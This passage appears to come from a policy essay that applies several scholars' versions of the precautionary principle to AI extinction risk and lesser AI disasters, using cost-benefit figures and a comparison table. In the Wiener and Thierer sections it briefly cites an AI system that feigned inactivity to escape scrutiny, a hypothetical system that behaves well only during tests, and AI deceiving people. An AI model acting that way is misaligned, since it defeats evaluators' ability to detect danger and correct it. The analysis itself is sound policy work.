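Extinction from AI would be severe enough for Posner's exception, because extinction is the harm he had in mind. He also defines a catastrophe as very unlikely, but it would be perverse to exclude AI because some experts think the danger is too probable. His inverse method would also apply. If the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing extinction from AI, dividing that by $24 quadrillion gives an implied annual probability of 1 in 24 million. The superforecasters' median, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is more than a thousand times higher. Posner would conclude that the world is spending too little, although the calculation doesn't show that more spending would help.

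For Sunstein, the two most important conditions are that the odds of catastrophe are unknown and that the cost of preventing it is tolerable. AI meets the first condition more easily than climate change does, because he now thinks regulators may be able to give a range of probabilities for climate change. Published estimates for AI run from almost zero to well above 10%, a range so wide that it is close to having no estimate. Whether the cost is tolerable depends on the precautionary measure.

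Wiener's case for early precaution depends on whether people could learn from experience before it was too late. AI systems fail often, so regulators have plenty of experience to learn from, and adaptive regulation may work well for most faults. But people could not learn from a loss of control that killed everyone. Smaller failures would help only if they had the same cause and people could see them. Tokson gives the example of a system that learned to seem inactive so that researchers would not scrutinize it. If a more capable system behaved well only during tests, regulators would see a good record until it caused a catastrophe, as with the technology in the earlier example that did all its damage at once. Wiener's exception therefore covers AI to the extent that its most dangerous failures would not show up in weaker systems or in testing.

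Under Graham's approach, whether the exception covers advanced AI would depend on the quality of the evidence. Researchers can test parts of the mechanism, such as whether systems deceive the people testing them, and he would probably want to fund that work before imposing a ban. He also accepted interim restrictions in some cases. His method starts with an agency preparing a rule, but agencies tend to deal with particular uses, such as medical devices or cars. The danger of extinction isn't tied to any single application, so an agency that examined one use at a time might never analyze it. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) considers the case for regulating AI as a technology as well as in its applications.

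Extinction would rank high under Goklany's criteria because of its permanence and death toll. But he would weigh AI's likely medical and economic benefits against that risk, as he did with genetically modified crops, and he gives no rule for which should count for more.

Thierer's conditions exclude extinction by AI if they all have to hold. Even the 10% in Tokson's survey is not a high probability. Examples of AI systems deceiving people are evidence that part of the mechanism works, but he wants evidence of actual harm. Immediacy is more open to dispute than it was when he wrote the list, because AI has advanced so quickly. If regulators judged immediacy by the last date on which they could still prevent the disaster, the threat might already be immediate, but demonstrability would remain the main obstacle.

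### AI disasters short of extinction

The conclusions change for a smaller disaster. If AI helped terrorists engineer a virus that killed five million people, and society then recovered, the loss at $2 million a life would be $10 trillion. The $60 billion precaution would break even only if it cut the probability of the attack by 0.6 percentage points, or about 1 in 170. A measure that is easily worthwhile against extinction could therefore be too expensive against this attack. The attack also falls outside Posner's definition, though he would still apply cost-benefit analysis to it.

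Five million deaths are more than enough to meet Sunstein's threshold. But he would have less reason to use maximin, because past epidemics and attacks give analysts some evidence about the odds. If they could estimate those odds, he would add a catastrophe premium to the expected loss. Wiener's argument about learning becomes weaker, since the survivors could study the attack and tighten the rules.

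Thierer might reach the opposite conclusion. One small attack of this kind would provide the evidence of physical harm that his list requires and make the danger of another immediate. If he counted the deaths as irreversible harm, he could then accept restricting the AI tools involved. His exception is more likely to cover the smaller disaster than extinction, while Wiener's and Posner's fit extinction better.

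Some of the harms people fear from AI might kill very few people. Phillips-Robins lists technologically enabled authoritarianism among possible future catastrophes. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would fall outside Sunstein's threshold, which is based on deaths, and Posner's, which concerns survival. Wiener's reasoning comes closer to covering it, because people living under such a regime would learn that allowing it had been a mistake but could not act on what they had learned.

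### From the loosest version to the strictest

The ranking below starts with the version that most readily supports a light measure against extinction, such as $60 billion of safety testing and monitoring. The last column shows whether each version supports halting AI development.

| Version | What decides the matter for AI | Testing and monitoring | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein, unknown odds | Whether the cost is tolerable | Yes | Probably not |
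| Wiener | Whether people could learn in time | Yes | Only if it creates no comparable danger |
| Posner | Severity, then how much the measure cuts the risk | Yes, on a modest guess at the odds | Yes, if the cut is large enough |
| Goklany | How much weight permanence gets | Unclear | Unlikely |
| Graham | The quality of the evidence | Possibly, as an interim measure | No, without much better evidence |
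| Thierer, read strictly | Immediate harm that someone can demonstrate | No, if the law requires it | No |

Sunstein's version of the exception covers advanced AI most readily because it requires no estimate of the odds. Wiener's covers it more readily than Posner's because Wiener adds a premium to the expected loss and uses a higher value per life, although he also examines side effects more closely. Goklany's is the hardest to place because it depends on weights that he never gives. Thierer would not object to voluntary testing by companies or to research that restricted nobody, since neither needs an exception.

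For a halt, Posner's version becomes looser than Sunstein's. Posner sets no fixed limit on cost, so he could support giving up $30 trillion if that cut the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 800. Under his modest precautionary principle, he would also give less weight to any part of the $30 trillion that was extra consumption in rich countries. A halt probably fails Sunstein's conditions on losses and gains, although he does not treat them as strict requirements.

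Maximin creates a further difficulty for Sunstein and Tokson. Testing would make extinction less likely but not impossible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without it, and maximin, strictly applied, gives no reason to prefer testing. It would favour a halt if a halt removed the possibility of extinction, but Sunstein's cost limit tends to exclude a halt. To defend light measures such as those in the Californian bill, he and Tokson have to consider how likely the worst case is as well as how bad it is. They don't need a precise estimate, since almost any credible probability would justify cheap testing that works, but their argument is then closer to Posner's break-even reasoning than to maximin.

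It is also unclear whether a halt would remove the danger. A country that stopped while others continued would lose the benefits and might leave development to less careful people. Wiener would count this as a countervailing risk, and it partly explains the worry about China that the R Street study describes. An agreement among all the leading countries would avoid much of the problem but would be far harder to reach. Leigh cites economists whose model of AI includes both explosive growth and extinction. In some versions, people would prefer that nobody develop the technology, which supports a halt everywhere more than a halt in one country.

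A temporary pause is easier to justify than a permanent halt under several versions of the exception. By Posner's method, with each life valued at $2 million, a one-year pause that gave up $3 trillion would break even if it cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 8,000. Sunstein could support paying for a pause to keep an option open, and Graham might accept it as an interim restriction. Both would want to know what researchers expected to learn during the year, because a pause that produced neither new information nor better safeguards would only postpone the same decision.
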